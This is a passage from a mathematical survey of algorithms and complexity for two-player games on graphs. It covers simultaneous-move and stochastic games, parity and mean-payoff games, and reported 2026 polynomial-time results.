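Without chance moves, a game with visible moves and a target always has value 0 or 1. With simultaneous moves the value may not even be a fraction, as in this game adapted from Bertrand and colleagues:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | Max wins | play again | Max loses |
| **Row 2** | Max wins | Max loses | play again |
| **Row 3** | Max loses | Max wins | Max wins |

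Suppose Max plays rows 1 and 2 with probability q each, and row 3 otherwise. Against column 1 Max wins with probability 2q. Against either of the other columns, the expected payoff is qv + 1 − 2q. Setting both equal to v gives

v² − 4v + 2 = 0

so v = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Max plays each of the first two rows with probability 0.293. Bertrand and colleagues print a formula for a discounted version that has a sign error. Without discounting it would give √6 − 2, or about 0.449, which doesn't satisfy the equation.

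### When a value exists

Donald Martin proved in 1998 that a simultaneous-move game has a value in randomised strategies if its payoff is bounded and Borel and each player has finitely many choices at every position. This result is called Blackwell determinacy, after David Blackwell. The earlier game in which both players name a whole number shows why the number of choices must be finite.

A value in Martin's sense may require strategies that are both randomised and dependent on an unlimited history. The standard example is the Big Match, in which Max wants a high long-run average:

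| | Min: left | Min: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Max continues** | 1 for this round | 0 for this round |
| **Max stops** | 0 forever | 1 forever |

Min can hold Max to 1/2 by tossing a coin in every round. If Max stops with the same positive probability in every round, Min can always play left, so Max eventually stops and gets 0 forever. If Max never stops, Min can always play right, and the average is again 0. Bertrand and colleagues show that Max can't guarantee more than 0 with any finite memory, nor with a strategy that depends only on the round number. Yet Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson proved in 1968 that the value is 1/2, using strategies that depend on the whole history. Researchers later found that Max can get as close to 1/2 as desired by knowing the round number and storing one extra bit.

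### Probabilities too small to write down

The patience of a strategy is 1 divided by the smallest positive probability it uses. In hide-or-run, for example, a strategy that runs with probability 0.01 has patience 100. Kristoffer Arnsfelt Hansen, Michal Koucký and Peter Bro Miltersen showed in 2009 that some games require enormous patience.

Their game, called purgatory, makes Max win k stages of hide-or-run in a row. Being hit loses the whole game, and a quiet round, in which Max hides and Min waits, sends Max back to the first stage. The value is still 1. But to win with probability 1 − ε, where ε is below 1/2, Max needs a patience of at least

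(1/ε)^(2^(k−1))

With two stages and ε = 0.1, Max should run with probability 1/100 in the first stage and 1/11 in the second. If Min keeps waiting in the second stage, Max returns to the first about ten times on average and takes the risk of 1/100 each time. The total risk is then about 1/10. Every further stage squares the smallest probability:

| Stages | Smallest probability needed to win 90% of the time |
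|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−1 |
| 2 | 10^−2 |
| 3 | 10^−4 |
| 5 | 10^−16 |
| 10 | 10^−512 |

Standard double-precision arithmetic can't represent the last of these numbers. With 30 stages, the smallest probability has more than 500 million zeros after the decimal point.

Min may also need high patience. In a symmetrical version with value 1/2, a player needs a patience of at least (4/3)^(2^(k−1)) to get within 1/4 of the value, which is about 10^64 for k = 10. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (2015) shows that doubly exponential patience is also enough for both players. Even a game with only one position where play can continue may require patience exponential in the number of choices.

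### The cost of computing the value

Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that deciding whether a game's exact value reaches a threshold t is at least as hard as the sum-of-square-roots problem, which is to decide whether √b₁ + … + √bₙ is greater than a, given whole numbers a and b₁ to bₙ. The sum can be extremely close to a, and nobody has proved that a polynomial number of digits is always enough to tell them apart. The problem is not known to be in NP. The reduction builds positions whose values contain the square roots and adds a chance move that averages those values.

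In November 2026, *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* strengthened this result using straight-line programs, which build an integer from 0 and 1 by addition, subtraction and multiplication. Deciding whether that integer is positive is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots, because repeated squaring can produce numbers with exponentially many digits.

Simultaneous moves can multiply values, because a 2 by 2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) and no saddle point has value (ad − bc)/(a + d − b − c). From two positions with values 1/2 + x/2 and 1/2 + y/2, Asadi and Chatterjee build a third with value 1/2 + xy/16. Repeating this construction ten times, starting from 1 and using each result as both inputs to the next, produces a value that differs from 1/2 by only about 10^−462. Comparing a position's value with 1/2 is hard even without chance moves or cycles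 and with only two choices per player. Backward induction takes few steps on such a graph, but its fractions become too long to write down.

The same paper improved the upper bounds. ∃ℝ is the class of decision problems that can be translated into asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. TFNP is the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

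| Task | Earlier bound | Bound in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the probability of reaching a target at least t? | "no" answers in ∃ℝ | "yes" and "no" answers in ∃ℝ |
| Is the long-run average at least t? | PSPACE | "yes" and "no" answers in ∃ℝ |
| Compute either value to a given number of digits | TFNP, if checking may call an NP solver | TFNP |

Two 2026 preprints, one by Alex Meiburg and one by OpenAI, present proofs that ∃ℝ is contained in the counting hierarchy, a family of complexity classes inside PSPACE based on counting solutions. If these proofs are correct, the first two tasks are in the counting hierarchy too.

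For the third task, a solution must include strategies with extremely small probabilities. Asadi and Chatterjee write each number as a sum of a few signed powers of two. The number 2^(−2^n) takes about n bits in this notation, because its exponent is written in binary. Ordinary floating-point notation can also store this number compactly, but it needs 2^n − 1 digits for 1/2 − 2^(−2^n). In the new notation this difference has two terms, so a computer can check a solution exactly.

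No one yet knows whether the value can be approximated in polynomial time. The algorithm Kalai lists requires visible moves. *Concurrent Stochastic Games with Stateful-discounted and Parity Objectives* (2024) gives approximation algorithms that run in polynomial time if the number of positions is fixed. For discounted games, *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) reports that finding optimal strategies is in UEOPL, a subclass of TFNP, but that its exact complexity is open.

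### What one can compute without probabilities

The attractor algorithm can still find the positions from which Max can guarantee a win. A position joins Max's attractor if one of its rows leads only to positions that have already joined. The algorithm takes time proportional to the total number of cells in the tables. Min can guarantee avoiding the target from any position in a set of non-target positions if each position in the set has a column that leads only to positions in the set. Neither player can guarantee a win from the starting position of hide-or-run.

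For other payoffs, one can turn the game into two games with visible moves and solve both with the earlier algorithms. In one, Max announces a row first at every position, which gives the pure maximin. In the other, Min announces a column first, which gives the pure minimax. The value with randomisation lies between these two values.

For example, suppose Max can take a sure payoff s or play a table with rows (3, 5) and (6, 2). The row minima are 3 and 2, and the column maxima are 6 and 5, so the table is worth between 3 and 5. If s is 2, Max should play the table, and if s is 6, Max should take the sure payoff. If s is 4.5, these bounds don't determine the choice. The table's value is 4, so Max should again take the sure payoff.

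In a win-or-lose game without chance, the two ends are either equal or 0 and 1. A different method then gives more information. De Alfaro and colleagues find the positions from which Max can reach the target with probability 1 as follows:

1. Find the positions where Min can keep the play away from the target forever.
2. Remove them, and forbid Max any row that might lead to a removed position. Remove any position where Max has no row left.
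3. Repeat with the remaining positions and rows until nothing changes.

In the game with unlimited throws, Min can't trap the play, so both throws remain and Max can choose between them with equal probability. In hide-or-run, the only trap at first is the position where Max has been hit. To avoid it, Max must never run. But if Max can only hide, Min can keep the play at the start by waiting, so the algorithm removes the start as well.

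This takes quadratic time, as does a related algorithm for deciding whether the value is 1. If there are chance moves, both algorithms need only the set of possible results, not their probabilities.

### Tables that never force players to randomise

Pure strategies can suffice even when players move simultaneously. In *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games*, Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021) proved that if the table at every position is a tight game form (which they call "determined"), the whole game behaves like one with visible moves. For any Borel winning condition, one player then has a pure winning strategy. If there are chance moves, both players have pure optimal strategies. For parity conditions on a finite graph, these strategies can be positional.

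The following table is tight, although its top left corner is matching pennies:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | x | y | z |
| **Row 2** | y | x | z |
| **Row 3** | z | z | z |

Either player can force z. If z is good for Max, row 3 wins, and if it is good for Min, column 3 wins.

Tight tables are enough when Max has to reach a target. Let W be the set of positions from which Max has already been shown to win. At any other position, a tight table has either a row that leads only into W, so Max can force the play into W without seeing Min's choice, or a column that leads only outside W, so Min can keep the play out without seeing Max's choice. The order in which the players announce their moves therefore makes no difference, and both versions with visible moves have the same attractor. Bordais and colleagues extend this to other conditions by proving that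 a game with tight tables is determined exactly when its version with visible moves is.

They also prove a converse. For any table that isn't tight and any Borel condition that some plays meet and others don't, there is a game with that condition in which this table is the only real choice and neither player has a pure winning strategy. A table is therefore safe to use in every graph exactly when it is tight. *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games* (2021) studies a wider class, the tables that guarantee optimal strategies for reaching a target even if those strategies must be randomised. The hide-or-run table isn't in this class.

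A particular game can have a pure saddle point without tight tables. Arthaud, Orzech and Rinard (2024), in *Edge-dominance games on graphs*, study two players who each stand on a corner of a directed graph and simultaneously stay or move to a neighbouring corner. The game stops with a fixed probability after each round, and a player then wins 1 from the opponent if an arrow runs from the player's corner to the opponent's. On a directed triangle, this is repeated rock-paper-scissors, and both players must choose all three moves with equal probability.

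On a directed square, if the players start at the same corner or at opposite corners, each can guarantee at least 0 with a simple rule:

- If both are at the same corner, move against the arrow.
- If they are at opposite corners, move along the arrow.
- If the opponent is at the end of an arrow from your corner, stay.

Whatever the opponent does, one of these three cases applies again after the move. Both players can use the rule, so the value is 0 and neither player has to randomise. But each round has nine different results, so the tables aren't tight.

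### Hidden information

Players may also have to randomise when they take turns but can't see everything. Bertrand and colleagues use a small version of poker. Each player puts 1 into the pot, and Max draws a card that is a spade with probability 1/4. Max can check, which wins the pot with a spade and loses it otherwise. Max can also raise. Min, who can't see the card, then either folds and loses 1 or calls. If Min calls, each player adds 2, and Max wins 3 with a spade and loses 3 otherwise.

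Max should always raise with a spade, since checking never pays more. The remaining question is whether to bluff by raising without one. The expected payoffs are:

| | Min calls a raise | Min folds |
|---|---|---|
| **Max never bluffs** | 0 | −0.5 |
| **Max always bluffs** | −1.5 | 1 |

The pure maximin is −0.5 and the pure minimax is 0, so there is no pure saddle point. If Max bluffs with probability b, the expected payoff is −1.5b when Min calls and −0.5 + 1.5b when Min folds. These are equal at b = 1/6, so Max should bluff with one in six of the other cards. Min should call half the time, and the value of the game is −0.25.

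As with hidden coins, backward induction fails because Min can't tell the positions apart. If Max had to show the card, Min would fold against a spade and call otherwise, so Max would never bluff and the value would be −0.5 with pure strategies. When a hidden-information game ends after finitely many moves and the players remember everything they have seen, a method by Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel turns it into a linear program whose size is proportional to that of the game tree. This avoids listing the pure strategies, whose number can be exponential.

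Endless games with hidden information can require far more memory than those with visible moves. In an example by Bertrand and colleagues, Max secretly picks a set of 10 numbers from 1 to 20. There are 184,756 such sets, and Max shows Min half of these sets, leaving out the one picked. Min then has 92,378 guesses. The game restarts if one is right, and Max wins if all are wrong. Min can keep the game going forever by guessing the sets that Max didn't show, but has to remember which ones those are, and there are more than 2^184,000 possibilities.

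## Checking a claimed value and the cost of finding it

Checking a claimed value requires a strategy for each player as well as the number. If Max's claimed positional strategy is fixed, only Min has choices left, and the lowest payoff Min can reach is the amount Max's strategy guarantees. If Min's strategy is fixed instead, the highest payoff Max can reach is the most that Min's strategy allows. The value lies between these two payoffs, so if they are equal, the value is that payoff and both strategies are optimal.

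### Two one-player problems

In the earlier mean-payoff game, Max can stay at x for 1 or go to y for 4, and Min can return from y to x for −1 or stay there for 2. Suppose the claimed value is 1.5, with Max going to y and Min returning to x. If Max's move is fixed, Min can choose between cycles with averages 1.5 and 2, so Max is guaranteed at least 1.5. If Min's move is fixed, Max can choose between averages of 1 and 1.5, so Max can get at most 1.5. The claim is correct because the two bounds are equal.

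Fixing a strategy leaves a much easier problem. The table shows what remains when Max's strategy is fixed:

| Payoff | What Min looks for | Method |
|---|---|---|
| At terminal positions | the lowest payoff within reach, counting endless play as 0 | graph search |
| Parity | a cycle whose largest priority is odd | for each odd priority p, ignore higher priorities and look for a cycle through p |
| Mean | the cycle with the lowest average | Karp's algorithm, in O(nm) time |
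| Discounted | the lowest discounted total | linear programming |
| Any of these with chance moves | the lowest expected payoff | linear programming |

Post and Ye (2012) showed in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* that the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, takes a strongly polynomial number of steps for discounted payoffs without chance. A strategy with memory can be checked in the same way on a larger graph, where each position pairs an original position with a memory state.

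Playing the two strategies against each other isn't enough to show that both are optimal. Suppose Max owns p and can take a loop worth 0 or move to q for 1, while Min owns q and has two edges back to p, one worth −1 and one worth 0. The value is 0, because Max can secure it with the loop and Min can secure it by always taking the −1 edge. If Max loops, the average is 0 whatever Min plans to do at q, so planning to take the edge worth 0 is a best reply. But against that plan Max can go back and forth for an average of 1/2. Checking each strategy against the opponent's best reply therefore gives a guarantee of 0 and a ceiling of 1/2, which shows that Min's strategy isn't optimal. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, point out that a best reply to an optimal strategy need not be optimal, so one has to check both players' strategies.

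### Short proofs for both answers

When both players have optimal positional strategies, the question "is the value at least t?" is in both NP and coNP. An optimal strategy for Max is a short proof of a yes answer. It lists one move per position, and we can compute the payoff it guarantees in polynomial time and compare it with t. An optimal strategy for Min likewise proves a no answer, because it keeps Max's payoff below t. The question therefore can't be NP-complete unless NP equals coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

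This argument assumes that the input is the whole graph. In chess on an n by n board, a positional strategy may list moves for exponentially many positions, so it isn't a short proof.

Marcin Jurdziński sharpened the result in 1998 by placing parity and mean-payoff games in UP and coUP. UP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has exactly one proof that passes the check. Optimal strategies may not be unique, because two moves can be equally good. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026) note in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* that the simplest argument uses values instead. The values of a discounted game are the only numbers that the update in value iteration leaves unchanged. In the example with x and y and a discount factor of 0.9, these numbers are 31/19 and 26/19. A checker applies one update, confirms that neither number changes, and compares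 the number at the starting position with t. The same numbers prove the answer whether it is "yes" or "no". Mean-payoff and parity games translate into discounted games, so the result holds for them too.

### Why the values alone may not be enough

In a discounted game, anyone who knows the values can find optimal strategies by choosing the best move at each position. This can fail in a mean-payoff game, because all the values can be equal while some moves are still mistakes. Dorfman and Zwick proved that finding optimal strategies from the values is as hard as solving the game from scratch, up to polynomial factors, even if one already has an optimal strategy for the other player.

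The proof turns a game with unknown values into one whose values are all 0. It constructs a game in which every position has the highest value of the original game, μ, and the negative of that game, in which every position has value −μ. It then combines the two into a game whose values are the averages of theirs, which are 0 whatever μ is. A list of this game's values therefore contains no information. A program that recovers strategies from values would still have to find optimal strategies in this game, and calling it a polynomial number of times is enough to solve the original game.

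Knowing the potentials as well as the values solves the problem. As in the algorithm of Gurvich, Karzanov and Khachiyan, the potentials change the weights so that each player can simply choose the edge with the best new weight. Checking each edge once then proves that the values are correct and the strategies are optimal. If values differ between positions, each player compares the values first and uses the new weights to break ties. A published solution to a mean-payoff game should therefore include either the strategies or the potentials.

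### Translating parity games into games with chance

An algorithm for simple stochastic games can solve parity, mean-payoff and discounted games too, because each type translates into the next.

**From parity to mean payoff.** Let n be the number of positions. Give every edge that leaves a position with priority p the weight nᵖ if p is even and −nᵖ if p is odd. Consider a cycle that visits no position twice and whose largest priority p is even and at least 1. It has at least one weight of nᵖ and at most n − 1 other weights, none below −nᵖ⁻¹, so its sum is at least

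nᵖ − (n − 1)nᵖ⁻¹ = nᵖ⁻¹ > 0

If all priorities on the cycle are 0, the sum is also positive. If the largest priority is odd, the sum is negative by the same calculation. Max therefore wins the parity game exactly when the mean-payoff value is positive. On the earlier six-position graph, priorities 1, 2, 3 and 4 become weights of −6, 36, −216 and 1,296. The value is 15 at the three positions where Max wins and −90 at the three where Min wins.

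The value v of a mean-payoff game can be recovered from the value of the same game with discounted payoffs, using the discount factor λ = 1 − 1/(4n³W), where W is the largest absolute weight. If Max plays optimally for the mean payoff, the total after k moves is at least kv − 2nW. The discounted payoff is a weighted sum of these totals, with weight (1 − λ)²λᵏ⁻¹ on the total after k moves, so it is at least v − 2nW(1 − λ). The same argument for Min gives an upper bound of v + 2nW(1 − λ). The two values therefore differ by at most 1/(2n²), which is small enough to recover v by rounding. In the example with x and y, λ is 127/128 and the discounted values are about 1.510 and 1.490, both of which round to 1.5.

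To turn a discounted game into a simple stochastic game, we replace each weight w with the probability (w + W)/(2W). After each move, the game stops with probability 1 − λ. If it stops, Max wins with the probability for the edge just used. A value of v then becomes a winning probability of (v + W)/(2W). With λ = 0.9, the value 31/19 at x becomes 107/152, or about 0.70.

All these numbers have polynomially many digits, although they can be huge. A parity game with 1,000 positions and 20 priorities leads to weights of about 10^60, so an algorithm whose running time is proportional to W is impractical for it.

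Andersson's thesis includes a proof, joint with Peter Bro Miltersen, that terminal, discounted, mean-payoff and parity games with chance moves are polynomial-time equivalent. *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (Gurvich and Miltersen, 2008) shows that stochastic mean-payoff games are as hard when the input numbers are written in unary (a payoff of five as five marks) as when they are written in binary. A pseudo-polynomial algorithm for these games would therefore give a polynomial one. Games without chance, which have had pseudo-polynomial algorithms for decades, have no such equivalence.

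### Subexponential algorithms

Walter Ludwig found the first subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic games in 1995. Suppose Max has two moves at each of Max's positions. The algorithm starts with any positional strategy σ, picks one of these positions at random, and calls itself to find the best strategy that keeps σ's move there. If switching that move would improve the strategy it found, it switches and calls itself again from the improved strategy.

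The second call is often short. Rank the k positions by how much Max can get while keeping σ's move there. If the random choice has rank r from the bottom, the improved strategy is already better than anything Max can get by keeping σ's move at any of the r lowest positions. The algorithm never returns to those moves, so only k − r positions still have a choice. If T(k) is the expected number of switches, then

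T(k) ≤ T(k − 1) + 1 + (T(0) + T(1) + … + T(k − 1))/k

which grows roughly like e^(2√k). For 100 positions, this is about 5 × 10^8, whereas Max has about 10^30 positional strategies.

Halman's *Strongly subexponential algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games* extended this kind of bound to positions with many moves and to discounted and mean-payoff games, with no dependence on the size of the numbers. His proof places the games in a class of optimisation problems that also contains linear programming. Zwick's *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* tightened the bound for a related method in July 2026. These algorithms all rely on random choices. Jurdziński, Mike Paterson and Uri Zwick found a deterministic one in 2006, but only for parity games.

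### Games that make strategy improvement slow

In 2009, Oliver Friedmann showed that the standard version of strategy improvement, which switches every improvable position to its best move, can take exponentially many rounds. Strategy improvement had for years seemed a promising candidate for a polynomial-time algorithm, because it rarely needed more than a few rounds in experiments. Friedmann built parity games in which Max's successive strategies go through all 2^k settings of a k-bit binary counter, although the number of positions is only polynomial in k.

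Post and Ye recount that John Fearnley adapted the construction to give an exponential lower bound for policy iteration, which is strategy improvement with a single player and chance moves. Friedmann, Thomas Dueholm Hansen and Zwick then derived subexponential lower bounds for randomised versions of the simplex method.

Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, proved that strategy improvement is fast if the discount factor is constant. They extended a result by Yinyu Ye, who bounded the number of rounds for one player by a constant times

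(mn/(1 − λ)) log(n/(1 − λ))

where m is now the total number of moves. This doesn't contradict Friedmann's result. Translating his parity games into discounted games brings λ exponentially close to 1, and the bound becomes exponential.

OpenAI's November 2026 work includes another lower bound on a particular method, the simplex method, which moves along the edges of a polytope (a many-dimensional solid with flat sides). OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that any two corners of a polytope are connected by a path with a polynomial number of edges. Huiberts explains that a simplex method that visits only exact corners therefore cannot always run in polynomial time, but versions that slightly perturb the numbers can.

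### Summarising a play in quasi-polynomial space

In 2017, Cristian Calude, Sanjay Jain, Bakhadyr Khoussainov, Wei Li and Frank Stephan found the first quasi-polynomial algorithm for parity games. It adds a short summary of the play to each position. Max wins as soon as the summary shows that the play has closed a cycle whose largest priority is even.

To build the summary, the algorithm marks some of the positions visited, in such a way that the largest priority between neighbouring marks is always even. If there are more than n marks on a graph with n positions, one marked position must have occurred twice, and the largest priority between its two visits is even. Storing all the marks would take too much memory. The algorithm therefore groups them into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and stores one number for each block: the largest priority seen since its last mark. When a priority p occurs,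 the algorithm updates the longest block for which one of these rules applies:

- If the block's number is below p, replace it with p.
- If p is even, the block is empty or has an odd number, and all shorter blocks have even numbers, merge the shorter blocks and the current position into a new block of this length, with number p.

It then clears all shorter blocks. Here is an example on a graph with three positions, whose priorities are 2, 3 and 4:

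| Priority | Block of 4 | Block of 2 | Block of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | 2 |
| 2 | – | 2 | – |
| 3 | – | 3 | – |
| 2 | – | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | – | 4 | – |
| 4 | – | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | – | – |

The 3 makes the number for the block of 2 odd, but the 4 that follows makes it even again. When the block of 4 fills up, there are four marks on three positions, so Max wins.

If Min follows a winning positional strategy in the parity game, every cycle has an odd largest priority, so the top block never fills. If Max follows a winning positional strategy, the top block always fills eventually. This turns the parity game into one where Max only has to reach a target, which can be solved by computing an attractor. With n positions and priorities up to d, there are about log₂ n blocks, each with at most d + 1 possible entries, so the larger graph has about n(d + 1)^(log₂ n) positions. Calude and colleagues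 bounded the running time by O(n^(⌈log₂ d⌉ + 6)).

### A barrier for play summaries

Researchers soon found other quasi-polynomial algorithms, but none was polynomial. Wojciech Czerwiński and colleagues explained why in 2019. The play summary is an example of a separating automaton, a machine that reads the priorities of a play one by one. It must accept every play from an n-position graph in which every cycle's largest priority is even, and reject every play from one in which every cycle's largest priority is odd. Any such automaton turns a parity game into a simpler game.

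According to *Parity games, the quasipolynomial era*, separating automata are equivalent to universal trees. A universal tree is an ordered tree that can hold every ordered tree of a given height with at most n leaves. Suppose n is 3 and the leaves are the root's grandchildren. The root's children in a three-leaf tree can then have 3, 2 + 1, 1 + 2 or 1 + 1 + 1 leaves. A tree whose root has children with 1, 3 and 1 leaves, in that order, can hold all of these. It has five leaves, while three children with three leaves each would need nine. Repeating this idea at every level gives a universal tree of quasi-polynomial size. Czerwiński and colleagues proved that no universal tree can be much smaller, so no algorithm based on a separating automaton can run in polynomial time.

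This barrier applies to algorithms that use one automaton for all graphs of a given size, but not to methods that use the structure of a particular graph or compute values as numbers. The single-automaton approach also failed to give quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games.

### Searching for a fixed point

The values of a discounted game are the fixed point of its update. Value iteration takes on the order of 1/(1 − λ) rounds to approach them, and this number can be exponential after the translations above. A search can instead choose the next point at which to evaluate the update, as binary search does for a single number.

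The difficulty is that the update may move a number the wrong way. Let x be the current guess, x\* the fixed point and f the update, and suppose the largest error is D. If coordinate i has this error and is too low, then

fᵢ(x) ≥ x\*ᵢ − λD = xᵢ + (1 − λ)D

so the update raises it, as it should. Any coordinate with a smaller error may move in the wrong direction, and the search cannot see which coordinate has the largest error.

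In earlier work, Chen and colleagues showed that a search needs only O(k log(1/ε)) evaluations for k coordinates and accuracy ε, but choosing the next point could take (1/ε)^k steps. Their decomposition theorem splits the coordinates into two groups. An outer search proposes numbers for one group, and an inner search solves for the other with those fixed. Haslebacher and Feodorov used this theorem to reduce the running time to (k log(1/ε))^O(√k). They split the coordinates into about √k groups of √k, so each search takes time exponential only in √k, while the numbers of evaluations multiply across the groups. This gave the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic and mean-payoff games.

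In October, Soleymani and Farina (2026) reduced the running time to quasi-polynomial in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. Their algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point and shrinks each side to 7/8 of its length in every round. For each coordinate, it chooses which face it can safely move inwards by solving many problems with half as many coordinates, each of which gives weak evidence, and taking a majority vote. By the equivalences above, the algorithm solves all the games with chance moves in this section.

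### The results of October and November 2026

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems (Fortnow, *Open No More*, 2026). *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, lists quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. Not every manuscript in the release has a computer-checked version in Lean.

The main result on games, dated 5 October, concerns stochastic mean-payoff games with visible moves. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, state it as follows. If L is the length of the input, an algorithm without random choices finds all positions with a value of at least 0 in

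2^O((log(L + 2))²)

steps. Soleymani and Farina point out that OpenAI's algorithms use the fact that raising the numbers before an update never lowers the results. Their own method doesn't need this property.

The polynomial-time algorithm followed in November. Kalai lists it next to OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The linear-programming manuscript, dated 24 November, contains a new search method for problems in which only the coordinate with the largest error gives a reliable signal, and Lu and colleagues adapt this method to fixed points. They prove that if an update never increases the largest coordinate difference between any two points, one can find, in time polynomial in q and the number of coordinates, a point that the update changes by at most 2^(−q).

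Soleymani and Farina had already explained the consequences of such a method. The translation from simple stochastic games needs only polynomially many digits of accuracy, so the method solves these games in polynomial time. The equivalences and translations extend this result to parity, mean-payoff and discounted games, with or without chance. The method can also approximate the values of discounted games with simultaneous moves in polynomial time.

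The algorithm handles misleading signals by simulating a market among experts. Each expert guesses four coordinates and how far each coordinate must move, then gains or loses wealth as the signals confirm or contradict the guess. The algorithm next evaluates the point given by the prices at which the market balances. There are too many experts to list, but many have the same wealth and make the same choices, so the algorithm can process them in polynomially many groups.

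The result on games therefore comes from the search method in the linear-programming manuscript, not simply from the theorem that linear programming is strongly polynomial. Sven Schewe found a more direct link in 2009, when he translated parity and mean-payoff games into linear programs, but some coefficients in those programs have exponentially many digits. A strongly polynomial algorithm solves the programs with polynomially many arithmetic operations, but each operation may take exponentially long on an ordinary computer. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that computers have checked the proofs in the November release.

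### A strongly polynomial algorithm for games without chance

Lu and colleagues also proved that deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games have strongly polynomial algorithms, so the number of operations depends only on the size of the graph. Their algorithm for discounted games repeats the check from the start of this section:

1. Choose a positional strategy for each player.
2. Compute Max's guarantee and Min's ceiling at every position. If they agree everywhere, stop.
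3. Use the fixed-point search to find new moves that reduce the largest gap by at least half, and return to step 2.

Repeatedly halving the gap brings it to zero after polynomially many steps. Every possible gap is a sum of the same polynomially many numbers, each multiplied by a small integer. Lu and colleagues prove that the nonzero gaps therefore fall into polynomially many ranges, each of which takes only polynomially many halvings to cross. A gap below the lowest range must be zero.

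If the game has chance positions, the algorithm replaces one of them with a terminal position of unknown payoff and finds the payoff that fits the original game. Each replacement roughly squares the running time. With k chance positions and a graph of size N, the algorithm takes N^O(2^k) operations, which is polynomial only if k is fixed.

### Choosing a method in practice

The new polynomial bounds are too large to be useful in practice. In Lu and colleagues' version, the fixed-point search evaluates its signals O(d^60 log(dR + 1)) times, where d is the number of coordinates and R limits the size of the guesses. For d = 10, the factor d^60 is already 10^60.

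Older methods are still the better choice in practice: Zielonka's algorithm for parity games, computing smallest credits for mean-payoff games with small weights, and strategy improvement or two-sided value iteration for games with chance. Their worst cases are rare. Soleymani and Farina cite two 2026 results on deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games, one by Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo and one by Loff and Skomra. Both give algorithms that run in polynomial time on average under small random changes to the weights.

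A game with few coin tosses can also be easy to solve. For simple stochastic games with n positions, k of them fair coin tosses, Lu and colleagues cite a bound of O(k2^k(k log k + n)) by Rasmus Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen. With ten coin tosses and 1,000 positions, this is about ten million steps.

A user can check the answer from any method by solving the two one-player problems, so they don't have to trust the program or the proof behind it.

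### Game types, strategies and costs

In the table, n is the number of positions, m the number of edges, d the number of priorities or colours and W the largest absolute weight. The bound for Büchi games is due to Krishnendu Chatterjee and Monika Henzinger, who improved on the O(mn) algorithm described earlier.

| Game | Strategies that are enough | Cost of solving |
|---|---|---|
| Visible moves, no cycles | positional | O(m) |
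| k different payoffs at terminal positions | positional | O(m + k log k) |
| Reaching or avoiding a set | positional | O(m) |
| Büchi and coBüchi | positional | O(n²) |
| Parity | positional | polynomial; O(n^(⌈log₂ d⌉ + 6)) with play summaries |
| Muller | pure, with up to d! memory states | that of a parity game with up to d! times as many positions |
| Mean payoff | positional | strongly polynomial; O(nmW) to test a whole-number threshold |
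| Discounted | positional | strongly polynomial |
| Terminal, parity, mean or discounted payoffs with chance moves | positional | polynomial |
| Chess or checkers on an n by n board, no limit on length | positional | EXPTIME-complete |
| One finite table, simultaneous moves | randomised | strongly polynomial, by linear programming |
| Discounted, simultaneous moves | randomised, without memory | polynomial for an approximate value |
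| Reaching a target, simultaneous moves | randomised, without memory; Max may only get close to the value | in TFNP for an approximate value |
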